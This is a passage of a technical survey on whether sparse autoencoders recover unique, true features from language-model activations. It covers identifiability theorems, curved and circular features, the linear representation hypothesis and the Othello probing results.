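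- The strengths of each observed set of active features must vary enough to fill a region of positive volume.

The dictionaries and codes then agree approximately, up to order and sign, and the difference between them shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. These conditions are much more realistic than requiring examples of every combination. But the elephant example still violates them, because any two inputs that share "elephant" also share "animal". After the paper's acceptance, Nelson and colleagues were translating the proof into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, when they found that their original condition on the strengths was too weak. They fixed the error by using the stronger condition above.

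Real autoencoders have much larger errors than the theorem allows. For k = 40 and activation vectors of length one, the bound in the proof can't exceed about 0.007, even if every other quantity in it is as favourable as possible. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the TopK autoencoder in the paper had a mean squared error of 0.166, or a typical error of about 0.41. This is roughly sixty times too large for the theorem to apply. The bound may well be stricter than necessary, since separate runs in one simulation agreed almost perfectly even though the typical error was about 0.03.

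### Features that are stored linearly but can't be read linearly

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility. Linear representation means that the activations y equal Az, where z is the vector of feature values. Linear accessibility, which the linear representation hypothesis can also suggest, means that a linear function can read each feature from the activations. Each feature i then has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with y is approximately zᵢ.

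Under superposition, a nonlinear method can recover all the features if the spark condition holds, but linear probes cannot read them all exactly. If the probe vectors are the columns of a matrix B, exact readout requires BᵀAz = z, even when only one feature is active. BᵀA must then be the N × N identity matrix, which has rank N. But A has only M rows, so the rank of BᵀA is at most M, which is less than N.

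Approximate readout is possible but needs more dimensions. The probe for feature i returns

bᵢ·y = z₁(bᵢ·a₁) + … + z_N(bᵢ·a_N),

where aⱼ is column j of A. Every other active feature can add a small error, and these errors may add up. Nonlinear recovery needs a number of dimensions roughly proportional to k log(N/k). Garg and colleagues prove that linear readout needs at least a multiple of (k²/log k) log(N/k), and that a multiple of k² log N is enough. The multiples depend on the error allowed.

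For a million features with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear readout about 20,000. A typical layer with 4,096 dimensions would be large enough only for nonlinear recovery. But these figures match the formulas only if the unknown multipliers in the formulas are set to one. The proof of the lower bound also doesn't cover this case, because it would require an allowed error above 2.2 for features whose values lie between −1 and 1. Garg and colleagues are mainly interested in much sparser codes. With 14 active features instead of 100, the formulas give about 160 and 830 dimensions, and both would fit in the layer. The number of dimensions needed for linear readout therefore depends heavily on how many features are active at once, which nobody knows for a real model.

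This matters for sparse autoencoders because the usual encoder is only a linear map followed by a simple nonlinear step. Garg and colleagues show that adding an offset and an activation function to a linear probe does not greatly increase the number of features it can read. An autoencoder could therefore have the right dictionary but be unable to compute the right codes.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether the encoder is the main problem. They generated data from known dictionaries of 50 to 10,000 features, then compared the encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for a sparse code separately for each activation vector. When FISTA used the true dictionary, the features it recovered had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true ones at every size. But when they kept an autoencoder's learned dictionary and replaced only its encoder with FISTA, recovery did not meaningfully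 improve, because the main problem was that the learned directions were wrong.

A classical method that alternates between improving the codes and improving the dictionary did better than the sparse autoencoders on small problems. With 100 features, ten active at a time, and 47 dimensions, it reached a correlation of about 0.98 from 1,000 examples. The sparse autoencoders still did worse when given more data. With 10,000 features, the classical method's correlation fell to about 0.3. The problem was still solvable with the true dictionary, but none of the methods could learn it from the data.

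Nelson and colleagues found a case in which the encoder was the main problem. Their simulated data had 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions. The dictionaries learned by AbsTopK, a version of TopK that also allows negative coefficients, agreed well between runs, with an average similarity of 0.935. But the overlap between the runs' active features, measured as the number active in both divided by the number active in either, was only 0.487. When they kept the dictionaries but replaced the encoders with a search algorithm, the overlap rose to 0.914. The two studies are compatible, since a better encoder can't make up for a bad dictionary but can make a large difference when the dictionary is good.

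### How far retrained autoencoders agree

Nobody knows the true dictionary for real activations, so researchers train several autoencoders on the same data with different random seeds and compare the dictionaries they learn. The features come in no particular order, so an algorithm first pairs the directions in two dictionaries one-to-one, making the average similarity as high as possible.

Paulo and Belrose count a feature as shared if it has the same partner whether features are matched by encoder weights or by decoder weights (the dictionary directions), with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Song and colleagues instead report the average similarity of the paired dictionary directions. Nelson and colleagues report this average and also compare which features are active on the same inputs.

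| Study | Activations | Autoencoder | Agreement of features | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | TopK, 32,768 directions | 42% shared | Not measured |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 directions | 30% shared | Not measured |
| Song and colleagues | Language model | TopK | 0.80 average | Not measured |
| Nelson and colleagues | Pythia-160M | TopK, 4,096 directions | 0.81 average | 0.40 |
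| Nelson and colleagues | Pythia-160M | AbsTopK, 4,096 directions | 0.87 average | 0.63 |
| Nelson and colleagues | DINOv2 (a vision model) | TopK, 4,096 directions | 0.84 average | 0.52 |

The percentages and averages conflict less than they seem to. If half the features matched perfectly and the other half had a similarity of 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half the features would count as shared. In the last column, an overlap of 0.40 with 40 active features per input means that two runs typically share only about 23 of them, even though the dictionaries have an average similarity of 0.81.

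Paulo and Belrose found that agreement between runs fell as they added directions to the autoencoder or allowed more of them to be active, and rose with longer training. The features that were active most often tended to appear in every run. Across nine runs with different seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in a run appeared in none of the others. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, so an interpretable feature will not necessarily appear in another run.

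The studies conflict on which method is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with a sparsity penalty than with TopK, while Song and colleagues found the reverse in their simulation. This may be because the simulation used the correct dictionary size and number of active features. No one can choose these correctly for a real network without already knowing its features.

### What disagreement between runs can show

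Runs can disagree even when the data are exactly linear, so these results don't rule out that activations are linear sums of features. In the same simulation by Nelson and colleagues, the dictionaries from ordinary TopK runs had an average similarity of 0.61, compared with 0.81 on real Pythia activations. TopK did badly partly because it allowed only positive coefficients, while the true ones could be negative. Allowing negative coefficients and using a better encoder raised the similarity to 0.999, without changing how the data were generated.

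The other premises can also fail in real networks. More than k features may be active at once, or some directions may be linearly dependent. Rare features may not appear in enough combinations, which would fit the finding that frequent features are more reproducible. Training may also stop at a poor solution. Paulo and Belrose favour this last explanation because the training objective has many local optima, but they also mention that different runs might find different linear approximations to nonlinear features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, examines how recovery depends on sparsity, geometry, data coverage and the method for computing codes. Each of these can hinder recovery even when the map is linear.

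Of the four autoencoders that Nelson and colleagues trained on real activations from Pythia-160M, the one with the best encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but also the least agreement between runs. They attribute this to training difficulties. But the same pattern could arise if many different dictionaries fit the activations almost equally well, in which case better training would not make the runs agree. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how close each run is to the best possible fit.

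If two runs give genuinely different features, they can't both have recovered the variables that generated the activations. Statistical identifiability is therefore necessary for structural identifiability, and Nelson and colleagues call it a "bare minimum" for interpreting a network. Their definition requires only agreement between runs, which can be measured without knowing the true features.

Agreement between runs is not enough to show that the features are correct, however, because runs can agree on a wrong answer, as with Darmois's construction. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in the Gemma Scope collection had started from the same random seed, and they suspect that this helped another team match features between layers. Different seeds would remove this problem, but not the one in the elephant example. If "elephant" and "animal"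 always have equal strengths when an elephant is present, the sparsest solution uses the sum of their directions for "elephant" and leaves "animal" inactive. Every run could find that solution, even though the map is exactly linear and "animal" should be active for every elephant.

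## What happens to sparse features when the map to activations is curved

The theorems on sparse features rely on linearity to exclude rival solutions. A rival set of feature values must decode to the same activation vectors, and hardly any rival can do this with a linear decoder. Suppose the features are equally sparse, but h, the map from features to activations, may be curved. The data may still determine which features are active on each input, but they no longer determine how strong those features are.

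### Two features whose strengths mix

The following counterexample is new and unpublished, but it uses only the rotating disc from the proof about general nonlinear mixtures.

This example uses two non-negative features. On some inputs neither is active. On others only one is, with a strength between 0 and 1. On the rest both are active, and their strengths are uniform over the unit square. We apply the disc map a, with an angle of 160° at its centre. It moves only points within 0.4 of (0.5, 0.5), and we write z′ = a(z) for the new values.

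The disc stays 0.1 away from both axes, so every input with fewer than two active features keeps its values, and every input with two active features still has two. The map also preserves the joint distribution, so if the true features are independent, the new ones are too.

For example, a leaves the strengths (0.7, 0) unchanged but maps (0.7, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.7). The rival decoder h′ = h∘a⁻¹ undoes the rotation and then applies h, so h′(0.5, 0.7) equals h(0.7, 0.5). Both models therefore produce the same activation vector for every input. The disc covers half of the square, so the models assign different strengths to half of the inputs where both features are active.

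The argument needs h to be one-to-one on the feature vectors that occur. It also needs the strengths of the two features to vary freely when both are active, since two features in a fixed ratio would leave no disc to turn. The density doesn't have to be uniform. If it is some other smooth positive function p, let the points flow with velocity

(−∂ψ/∂z₂, ∂ψ/∂z₁)/p,

where ψ is any smooth function that is zero outside the disc. The flow leaves p unchanged, because p times the velocity has zero divergence. With more than two features, the map can act on the first two and leave the others alone, as long as the others don't affect the distribution of the first two. This works even under superposition, because h only has to be one-to-one on sparse vectors.

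If h is linear, h′ is curved, so an analyst who insists on a linear decoder can reject h′. The analyst cannot use this test when h is itself curved.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) published a different counterexample in *A Sparsity Principle for Partially Observable Causal Representation Learning*. They were motivated by the case of a camera that photographs a car park every day, with different cars present each time. For linear mixtures without superposition, they prove that a linear encoder recovers the features up to order and scale if it loses no information and its codes have no more active entries on average than the true ones. This holds even if the features depend on one another. The proof requires that, for each feature, the active sets that leave it out together contain all the others. An "elephant" feature that never appears without "animal" violates this condition.

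They then show that the result fails for a nonlinear mixture of two Gaussian features, each of which is zero half the time. Expanding their formula gives

x₁ = 2 sinh(z₁/√2) cosh(z₂/√2)
x₂ = 2 sinh(z₂/√2) cosh(z₁/√2).

Cosh is never zero, so x₁ is zero exactly when z₁ is, and likewise for x₂ and z₂. The observations themselves are therefore a perfectly sparse code. But with z₁ fixed at 1, x₁ rises from 1.54 to 1.94 to 3.34 as z₂ goes from 0 to 1 to 2.

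An analyst who also required independence could reject this code. When both features are active, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are independent, because they depend only on z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ respectively. If x₁ and x₂ were also independent, both would have to be Gaussian, by the same argument that proves uniqueness in linear ICA, but they are not. The code in the disc example does meet the independence requirement, so sparsity and independence together don't determine the strengths.

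### Which features are active

Neither example changes the set of active features on any input, and no general theorem seems to settle whether the data can determine this set even when h is curved. *Nonlinear Blind Source Separation for Sparse Sources* claims that sparse sources can be separated from nonlinear mixtures up to an unknown transformation of each source, even with fewer observations than sources. The disc example shows that this fails when several sources are active together with freely varying strengths, so the claim needs a stronger kind of sparsity.

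One stronger condition is that each source is sometimes active alone. *Post-Nonlinear Sparse Component Analysis Using Single-Source Zones and Functional Data Clustering* (2012) uses stretches of a recording in which one source is active alone or dominates the others to estimate the nonlinear functions. In a post-nonlinear mixture, the sources still add up before the distortion, so what the analyst learns from single sources carries over to combinations. For a general curved h, it doesn't. (The structural sparsity of Zheng and colleagues is something else again, because it limits how many observations each source affects and not how many sources are active.)

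Suppose there are two features, that zero, one and two active features all occur with positive probability, and that the strengths can be arbitrarily close to zero. Inputs with no active features all map to the same activation vector. Inputs with only the first feature active map to a curve that starts at this point, and those with only the second active map to another curve that starts there. Inputs with both active spread over a surface without concentrating on any curve.

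An analyst can see the point, the two curves and the surface in the activations. Any other model with two non-negative features, related to the true ones by a smooth invertible map, must therefore have no active features at the point, one on each curve and two on the surface. It can't divide one curve between two features, because the code would have to pass through zero to switch between them. It also can't assign both curves to the same feature, because both start from zero and would overlap. So the active set is unique, up to swapping the two features.

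This fails if there is a gap between zero and the lowest strength of an active feature, for example if that strength is always at least 0.3. The two curves then no longer touch the central point, and an alternative model can treat them as two ranges of a single feature, with strengths from 0.3 to 0.6 on one curve and from 0.7 to 1 on the other. The number of active features on each input stays the same, so sparsity can't exclude this model. Requiring the features to be independent could exclude it, because the model's second feature is active only when its first one is.

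Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the analyst already knows which observations share an active set. They also assume that the features are Gaussian, that the active set doesn't depend on their values, and that h is piecewise linear, or made of flat pieces joined at their edges. If the codes are Gaussian within each group of observations that share an active set, and sparse enough overall, they match the true features up to order and scale.

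However, the assumption of piecewise linearity is fragile. In *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024) point out that piecewise linear functions can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Even if a piecewise linear function generated the data, a spurious solution may therefore be almost impossible to distinguish from it. As an example, they mixed two Gaussian sources with a piecewise linear approximation to a rotation whose angle depends on the radius. They initialized a variational autoencoder at the true solution, but training moved it to a plain rotation or reflection of the data. They were discussing an earlier theorem about Gaussian sources, which Xu and colleagues extend, so the extended result probably has the same weakness.

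### Straight directions on a curved feature

In practice, researchers fit sparse autoencoders, with their straight directions, to activations that may be curved. Suppose a network stores how warm it is, a single number z between 0 and 1, along the curve (z, z²). No single direction fits this curve, but two directions fit it exactly:

(z, z²) = (z − z²)·(1, 0) + z²·(1, 1).

| True value z | Activation vector | First coefficient | Second coefficient |
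|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.2, 0.04) | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | (0.8, 0.64) | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The first direction looks like a detector for mild weather because its coefficient peaks at z = 0.5 and is the same at 0.2 and 0.8. Neither direction's coefficient is proportional to z.

Training could still find these two directions every time. Two directions with non-negative coefficients can rebuild the whole curve only if the wedge between them contains it. For directions of length one, the narrowest such wedge gives the smallest total coefficient, and its edges are these two directions. Every run that fits the data exactly and minimises the total coefficient would therefore find them. The directions would then be statistically identifiable but not structurally identifiable. With more directions available, the optimum divides the wedge further,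 and each direction responds to a narrower range of temperatures.

On other shapes, the runs may find entirely different directions. If the activations are spread evenly around a circle centred on zero, three directions 120° apart can reconstruct every point exactly, with at most two active. Rotating all three by the same angle gives an equally good dictionary, so there are infinitely many. If the data instead form seven tight clusters around the circle, one for each day of the week, the best solution is seven directions with one active at a time, and good runs should all find these directions.

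Nelson and colleagues describe autoencoders as covering a curved surface with flat patches, and argue that different runs can agree on the individual patches. Their theorem makes no assumption about how the data arose, so it can apply to curved data, but its conditions are hard to meet all at once on such data. In the temperature example the reconstruction is perfect, but the theorem needs the pairs (z − z², z²) to fill a region of the plane, and they trace only a curve. If the patches have no more dimensions than the surface, the strengths can fill them. But flat patches then leave a reconstruction error that a dictionary of fixed size can't remove, so the theorem no longer guarantees perfect agreement.

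### Autoencoders trained on curved concepts

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in theory, in simulation and in a language model in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They use "manifold" to mean a curved shape with few dimensions, such as a circle or a bent sheet. They model an activation vector as the sum of a few points, each on its own manifold. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the model becomes the linear representation hypothesis. The model is much more restrictive than an arbitrary curved h, because the contributions of different concepts still add.

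They distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can represent a manifold:

- **Capture:** a small fixed group of directions spans the space that contains the manifold, and the same group is active everywhere on it.
- **Shattering:** each direction covers its own region, and few are active at once.
- **Dilution:** many redundant directions overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

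The last two are forms of tiling. A circle has one degree of freedom but lies in a plane, so they count two directions as enough to capture it.

Their capture theorem shows that if some k directions in the dictionary span the manifold's space, an idealised encoder can rebuild the manifold from those directions with an error proportional to the autoencoder's own. The theorem also requires every pair of directions in the dictionary to have a cosine below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value. For a circle, k = 2, so all directions must be at least 70.5° apart, and a fine tiling violates this condition. The theorem assumes that training has found suitable directions. It also leaves open which directions within the plane are chosen, so even perfect capture would identify only the plane, not a unique pair of features.

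The count of two also assumes that coefficients can be negative. An ordinary autoencoder's coefficients are non-negative, so two directions cover only a wedge of the plane, and a circle around the origin needs at least three. This restriction could make an autoencoder fall short of capture even if it handles curvature.

The simulation used 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, spirals and flat discs, placed at random orientations in 128 dimensions. Each of the two million training points was the sum of one point from each of four shapes. The TopK autoencoders trained on these points had 512 directions, with between 3 and 25 allowed to be active at once. The shapes were shattered when few directions were active and diluted when many were, and capture worked best in between, near four. This is odd because four of these shapes together span between ten and eleven dimensions on average, so four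 directions can't capture all of them at once. By the same count, all 48 shapes need only 126 of the 128 available dimensions, so the simulation didn't test superposition as the paper defines it.

The experiment on real activations used 25 autoencoders of five kinds, trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B with 500 million tokens of text. The autoencoders had 32,768 or 65,536 directions and explained between 84 and 96 per cent of the variance. For each of several concepts, such as colours, years and days of the week, a search picked directions one at a time, always taking the one that explained the most remaining variance. The concept's activations were then rebuilt from those directions alone. The fit kept improving well after the number of directions passed the number of dimensions that the concept spans, so none of the usual methods achieved compact capture on average. The paper classes this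 result as dilution, in which the number of directions involved is often about ten times the number of dimensions.

Individual directions responded to parts of a concept. For years, some responded to the last digit, and so were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. For days of the week, different directions responded to different days.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that retrained autoencoders disagree because many different tilings can cover the same shape. In support, they compared dictionaries from different kinds of autoencoder and found that the directions matched poorly, but the codes for points on a given manifold had much the same geometry in all of them. This is weaker support than it seems, because any autoencoder that rebuilds the activations well must preserve their geometry in its codes, as the paper notes. We would therefore expect the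 geometry to agree whatever caused the directions to differ. Curvature is also not a necessary cause, since retrained autoencoders can disagree even on exactly linear data. A better test would be whether the features for concepts known to be curved are less reproducible than the rest.

If the natural unit is a group of directions, researchers need a way to find the groups. Bhalla and colleagues, who call their approach "a workaround, not a solution", record only whether each direction is active and fit an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of directions tends to be active together or to exclude one another, after allowing for all the others. On one autoencoder, this recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. In a comparison on nine directions from three concepts, the Ising model and a simpler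 measure of co-activation separated the concepts most clearly, while the cosine similarity of the directions did not separate them. Nine directions are too few to establish much.

### When the curvature is slight

No real network is likely to be exactly linear, so it matters whether the uniqueness results degrade gradually. For linear ICA, they do. Buchholz and Schölkopf consider observations of the form

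x = Az + η·r(z),

where A is invertible, the sources are independent and non-Gaussian, r is a fixed nonlinear function and η is small. They choose A as the best linear fit, so r is uncorrelated with the sources. They prove that the curvature moves each extreme of kurtosis, or of a similar measure, by an amount proportional to η at most. The average correlation between recovered and true sources is then at least 1 − Cη², where C depends on the matrix and the sources. The loss is quadratic because tilting a direction by a small angle ε reduces its correlation with the original by only about ε²/2.

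To see the size of the effect, take two uniform sources with variance one and suppose

x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = z₂ + η·z₁(z₂² − 1).

With η = 0.05, the extra term is about 4.5 per cent as large as the second source. The direction of extreme kurtosis near z₂ then tilts by 2η, or 5.7°, so the estimate of z₂ contains about a tenth of z₁, though its correlation with the true source is still 0.994. The tilt occurs because the extra term from the curvature depends on the sources, whereas independent noise of the same size would cause no tilt. The error therefore always has the same sign, and collecting more data doesn't remove it.

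Buchholz and Schölkopf also treat mixing functions that nearly preserve distances, including strongly curved ones like the sheet rolled into a cylinder. They first search for the model of the data that best preserves distances, which flattens the sheet, and then apply linear ICA. They warn that the first step is hard to compute. Sparse autoencoders skip that step, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The theorem also requires the sources to have a bounded density, which excludes features that are often exactly zero.

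These theorems don't cover superposition. But if the dictionary A is known and satisfies the restricted isometry property with constant δ, any two sparse codes z that bring Az within ε of the same activation vector differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ). This bound holds whether the error comes from curvature or another source. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.5, it is 0.14.

The size of ε depends on how far each feature's path turns as the feature gets stronger. A path that follows a circular arc through 10° strays from the straight line between its ends by about 2 per cent of its length. At 90° this rises to 19 per cent, and no straight line usefully approximates a full circle. If an activation vector of length one combines 40 nearly perpendicular features of equal strength, each of which turns through 10°, the total error can reach about 0.02. This is three times the largest error that the theorem of Nelson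 and colleagues could allow for 40 active features.

A bound on the curvature also limits how far the disc can rotate. If the angle at the centre is 10° instead of 160°, no point moves by more than 0.02, so the rival strengths are close to the true ones.

Slight curvature stops behaving like bounded noise when the dictionary has directions to spare. Flatten the temperature curve to (z, ηz²). Two directions still fit it exactly:

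(z, ηz²) = (z − z²)·(1, 0) + z²·(1, η).

The coefficients stay the same however small η is, so the code doesn't approach z as the curve approaches a straight line. The stability bound doesn't rule this out, because the two directions become nearly parallel and δ approaches 1. A penalty on the size of the coefficients does little to prevent the split, because the two coefficients add up to z, which is about the size of the coefficient on a single direction.

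When the dictionary's size is limited, training reduces larger errors first, so it may represent a slightly curved feature with a single direction. Adding directions lowers the reconstruction error but makes training more likely to split the feature across several of them.

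## What the linear representation hypothesis claims and how well it is supported

Curvature in h can split one feature into two or leave its strength undetermined, so it matters how close to linear h is in real networks. Researchers usually justify treating h as linear by citing the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. Many of these papers rely on the hypothesis to justify a method, such as sparse autoencoders, without testing the hypothesis itself. The term covers several claims, and most of the evidence supports claims weaker than the one the uniqueness theorems need.

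### Several claims under one name

Lee and colleagues take a distinction from a 2024 post by Lewis Smith between the strong hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are directions, and the weak hypothesis, that some of them are. A single counterexample refutes the strong hypothesis, but the weak one is almost impossible to refute because its defenders can always reply that it doesn't cover the counterexample. The weak hypothesis is also too easy to confirm, since a single linear feature makes it true.

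Another claim is that a feature is linearly readable, meaning that a linear probe fitted to labelled examples can predict it from the activations. A further claim is that later layers rely on the same direction to compute the output. This does not follow from linear readability, because a network may carry information that it never uses. To test it, researchers edit the activations and check whether the output changes as expected.

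Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, divide the hypothesis differently, into two claims, either of which can be false while the other is true. The first is that each feature lies along a line, and the second is that the activation vector is a sparse sum of features.

Evidence for any of these claims may not carry over to other features or datasets. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scores 75 per cent on one test of analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", but below 30 per cent on a larger test. Lee and colleagues also describe a study of two language models by Merullo and co-authors (2025). The relation between a country and its capital, which often appear together in the training text, was approximately linear, but the relation between a company and its chief executive was not.

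Lee and colleagues therefore propose that every claim should specify a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. Write y(x) for the activation vector of input x at the chosen layer, and f(x) for the correct value of the feature. The feature is linearly represented if there are a matrix W and an offset b such that

average over the dataset of loss(W·y(x) + b, f(x)) ≤ ε,

where the loss measures the error of a prediction and ε is a tolerance chosen in advance. A second condition covers use: a specified edit to the activations must change the output in the corresponding way. Such a claim can be tested and found false, but it applies to only one feature at a time.

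### The version that the uniqueness theorems need

The theorems on sparse features assume that

y(x) = A·z(x) + a small error

for every input in the data, with z(x) sparse. Apart from the error, this is what Garg and colleagues call linear representation. The sum must account for everything in the activation vector, not just the part that a probe reads.

A feature can be stored linearly without being linearly readable, as we saw for superposition. The reverse is also possible. Suppose a network has two on-off features, z₁ for an elephant and z₂ for a ball, and stores them as

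y = (z₁, z₂, z₁z₂).

Two linear probes can read both features perfectly from the first two entries. But an image with both objects gives (1, 1, 1), whereas the vectors for the two objects alone add up to (1, 1, 0), so no dictionary of two directions fits all these vectors. With three directions, the sparsest exact code has one for an elephant alone, one for a ball alone and one for both together. When both objects are present, only the third direction is active. Both features meet Lee and colleagues' first condition without error, but the sparse code contains neither.

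More examples of linear features don't solve this problem. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a thousand perfect probes constrain at most a thousand dimensions, and the activations could be curved in the other 3,096. Statistical tests have a similar limitation. In one described by Lee and colleagues, Guo and co-authors (2025) found that a linear model based on attributes such as age and occupation fit embeddings better with the real attributes than with randomly shuffled ones. This shows that the linear part is larger than chance would produce, but the nonlinear part could still be large.

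A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error is computed over the whole activation vector, but it can be low even when the features are curved, as in the temperature example.

### Othello and the choice of features

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on 64 squares, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. OthelloGPT is a small language model with eight layers, trained on lists of moves to predict which moves are legal next, without any images or descriptions of the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that nonlinear probes could recover the state of the board from the model's activations but linear probes did poorly, which looked like evidence against linear representation.

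In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed only the probes' labels, from whether a disc was black or white to whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was. They trained the probes on 3.5 million games and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Probe | What it predicts for each square | Accuracy across layers |
|---|---|---|
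| Linear | Black, white or empty | 62–75% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white or empty | 63–99% |
| Linear | Mine, yours or empty | 91–99.6% |
| None (always guess the likeliest colour for that square and move) | Black, white or empty | 62% |

With the new labels, linear probes reached 99 per cent accuracy by the middle of the network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) confirmed that linear probes work, even in a single-layer version of the network. Nanda and colleagues also found that adding the probes' directions to the activations changed the predicted moves as expected.

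The labels matter so much because a linear probe computes a weighted sum, whereas a disc's colour is a product of two variables. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The colour is mt, where 1 means black. If the four combinations of m and t are equally common, mt is uncorrelated with both, so a probe that fits a weighted sum of them cannot predict the colour better than chance. It can still recognise empty squares, which make up about 46 per cent of the board on average over a game of 60 moves. If it guessed the colours of the other squares correctly half the time, its accuracy would be about 73 per cent, close to what the linear probes achieved with the original labels.

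Whether a representation counts as linear therefore depends on which features we choose. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose activation is the squared distance between two objects. It represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and a network that calculates gravity might need the squared distance. If we can choose any features, every representation is linear, because we could take the entries of the activation vector as the features.

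Sparsity doesn't supply the missing restriction here, though it could in other cases. Suppose each activation vector were exactly a sum of 64 directions, one for each square, with each direction chosen from three according to the square's state. Adding any vector v to all three directions for one square and subtracting v from all three for another would leave every activation vector unchanged, because each square always has exactly one active direction. The data therefore determine at most the differences between a square's three directions. The theorem on sparse sums doesn't apply, because it requires data with many combinations of features, and two states of the same square never occur together.

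### Circular days and months

Some features seem to need more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates divides it into simpler parts that either vary independently, as the latitude and longitude of a place might, or never occur together, such as breeds of dog. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates depend on each other and are usually both non-zero.

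*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* looked for features that cannot be split into separate lower-dimensional ones. It grouped the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by similarity, then rebuilt the activations from each group alone. In GPT-2, days of the week, months and years each appeared in order around a circle. These three groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a score for irreducibility. Few of the other high-scoring groups were easy to interpret, and the researchers could not tell whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

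They also asked three models questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions correctly. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10, despite having circular representations of both days and months, so a network can have a circular representation without being able to do arithmetic with it. In the two larger models, editing the circular representation changed the answers.

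These circles contradict the claim that every feature lies along a line, but not the claim that features add. Engels and colleagues propose the sum

y = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …,

where each fᵢ is a short list of numbers, such as the two coordinates of a point on a circle. The columns of Vᵢ span the plane or larger space in which the feature lies. The axes within that space are not unique, because for any invertible matrix Q

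Vᵢfᵢ = (VᵢQ⁻¹)(Qfᵢ).

The space itself might still be uniquely determined. Hillar and Sommer identify a direction by intersecting subspaces, and the same idea works for planes. If three planes are linearly independent, the span of the first and second intersects the span of the first and third only in the first plane. A uniqueness theorem for whole planes therefore seems possible, although it would not justify interpreting a single direction within a plane.

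A sparse autoencoder's directions can be unique only if the weekday feature occupies just seven points on the circle rather than filling it. Engels and colleagues found some support for a continuous circle in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" lay slightly closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" did.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL, and report their main results for Llama. They gave the model sentences that combined each day with 22 different clock times. The time shifted the weekday's position around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation between clock times (99.8 per cent) lay outside the plane of the ring. Moving an activation halfway towards the next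 day barely changed the hour the model predicted.

Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved activations towards the centre of the ring along the line for one of the days, so they didn't fill the gaps between days either. This supports the picture of seven separate states. However, days of the week are discrete, so the result may not extend to continuous concepts such as colour.

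The same paper contains a more direct test of whether features add. Gupta and colleagues took excerpts of web text that ended in the name of a day, and replaced that name with each of the other six. If the context and the day contribute separately to the activation, changing the context should move the activations for all seven days by the same amount. This is roughly what happened. For a given day, the typical distance of activations from their average was 0.65 times the ring's radius, and it fell to 0.23 after the researchers removed the shift that all seven days shared. The shared shift therefore accounts for about seven-eighths of the squared distance.

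This is good evidence that one group of features combines with its context approximately by addition. But the measurement covers only two dimensions of a much larger activation vector, and contexts also changed the size of the ring, which would not happen if the features and the context contributed separately. The transformer architecture also makes some additivity likely, because each layer adds its output to a running total that starts with a vector for the current word.

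### Codes that use magnitude

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) described a different kind of counterexample in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and stores all it retains of the sequence in a single activation vector. They trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30. All the networks learned the task, and the smallest repeated 95 per cent of sequences without error.

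The smallest networks seemed to use the same direction for a symbol wherever it appeared in the sequence, and to record its position by the size of its contribution, rather than giving each position its own set of directions. Similarly, the position of each digit in 0.372 determines the size of its contribution to the number. To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the symbol with the largest contribution, removes that contribution, and then does the same with the next largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation.

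To test the idea, they edited the activation vector to replace one or more symbols and checked whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. They compared edits based on three possible codes.

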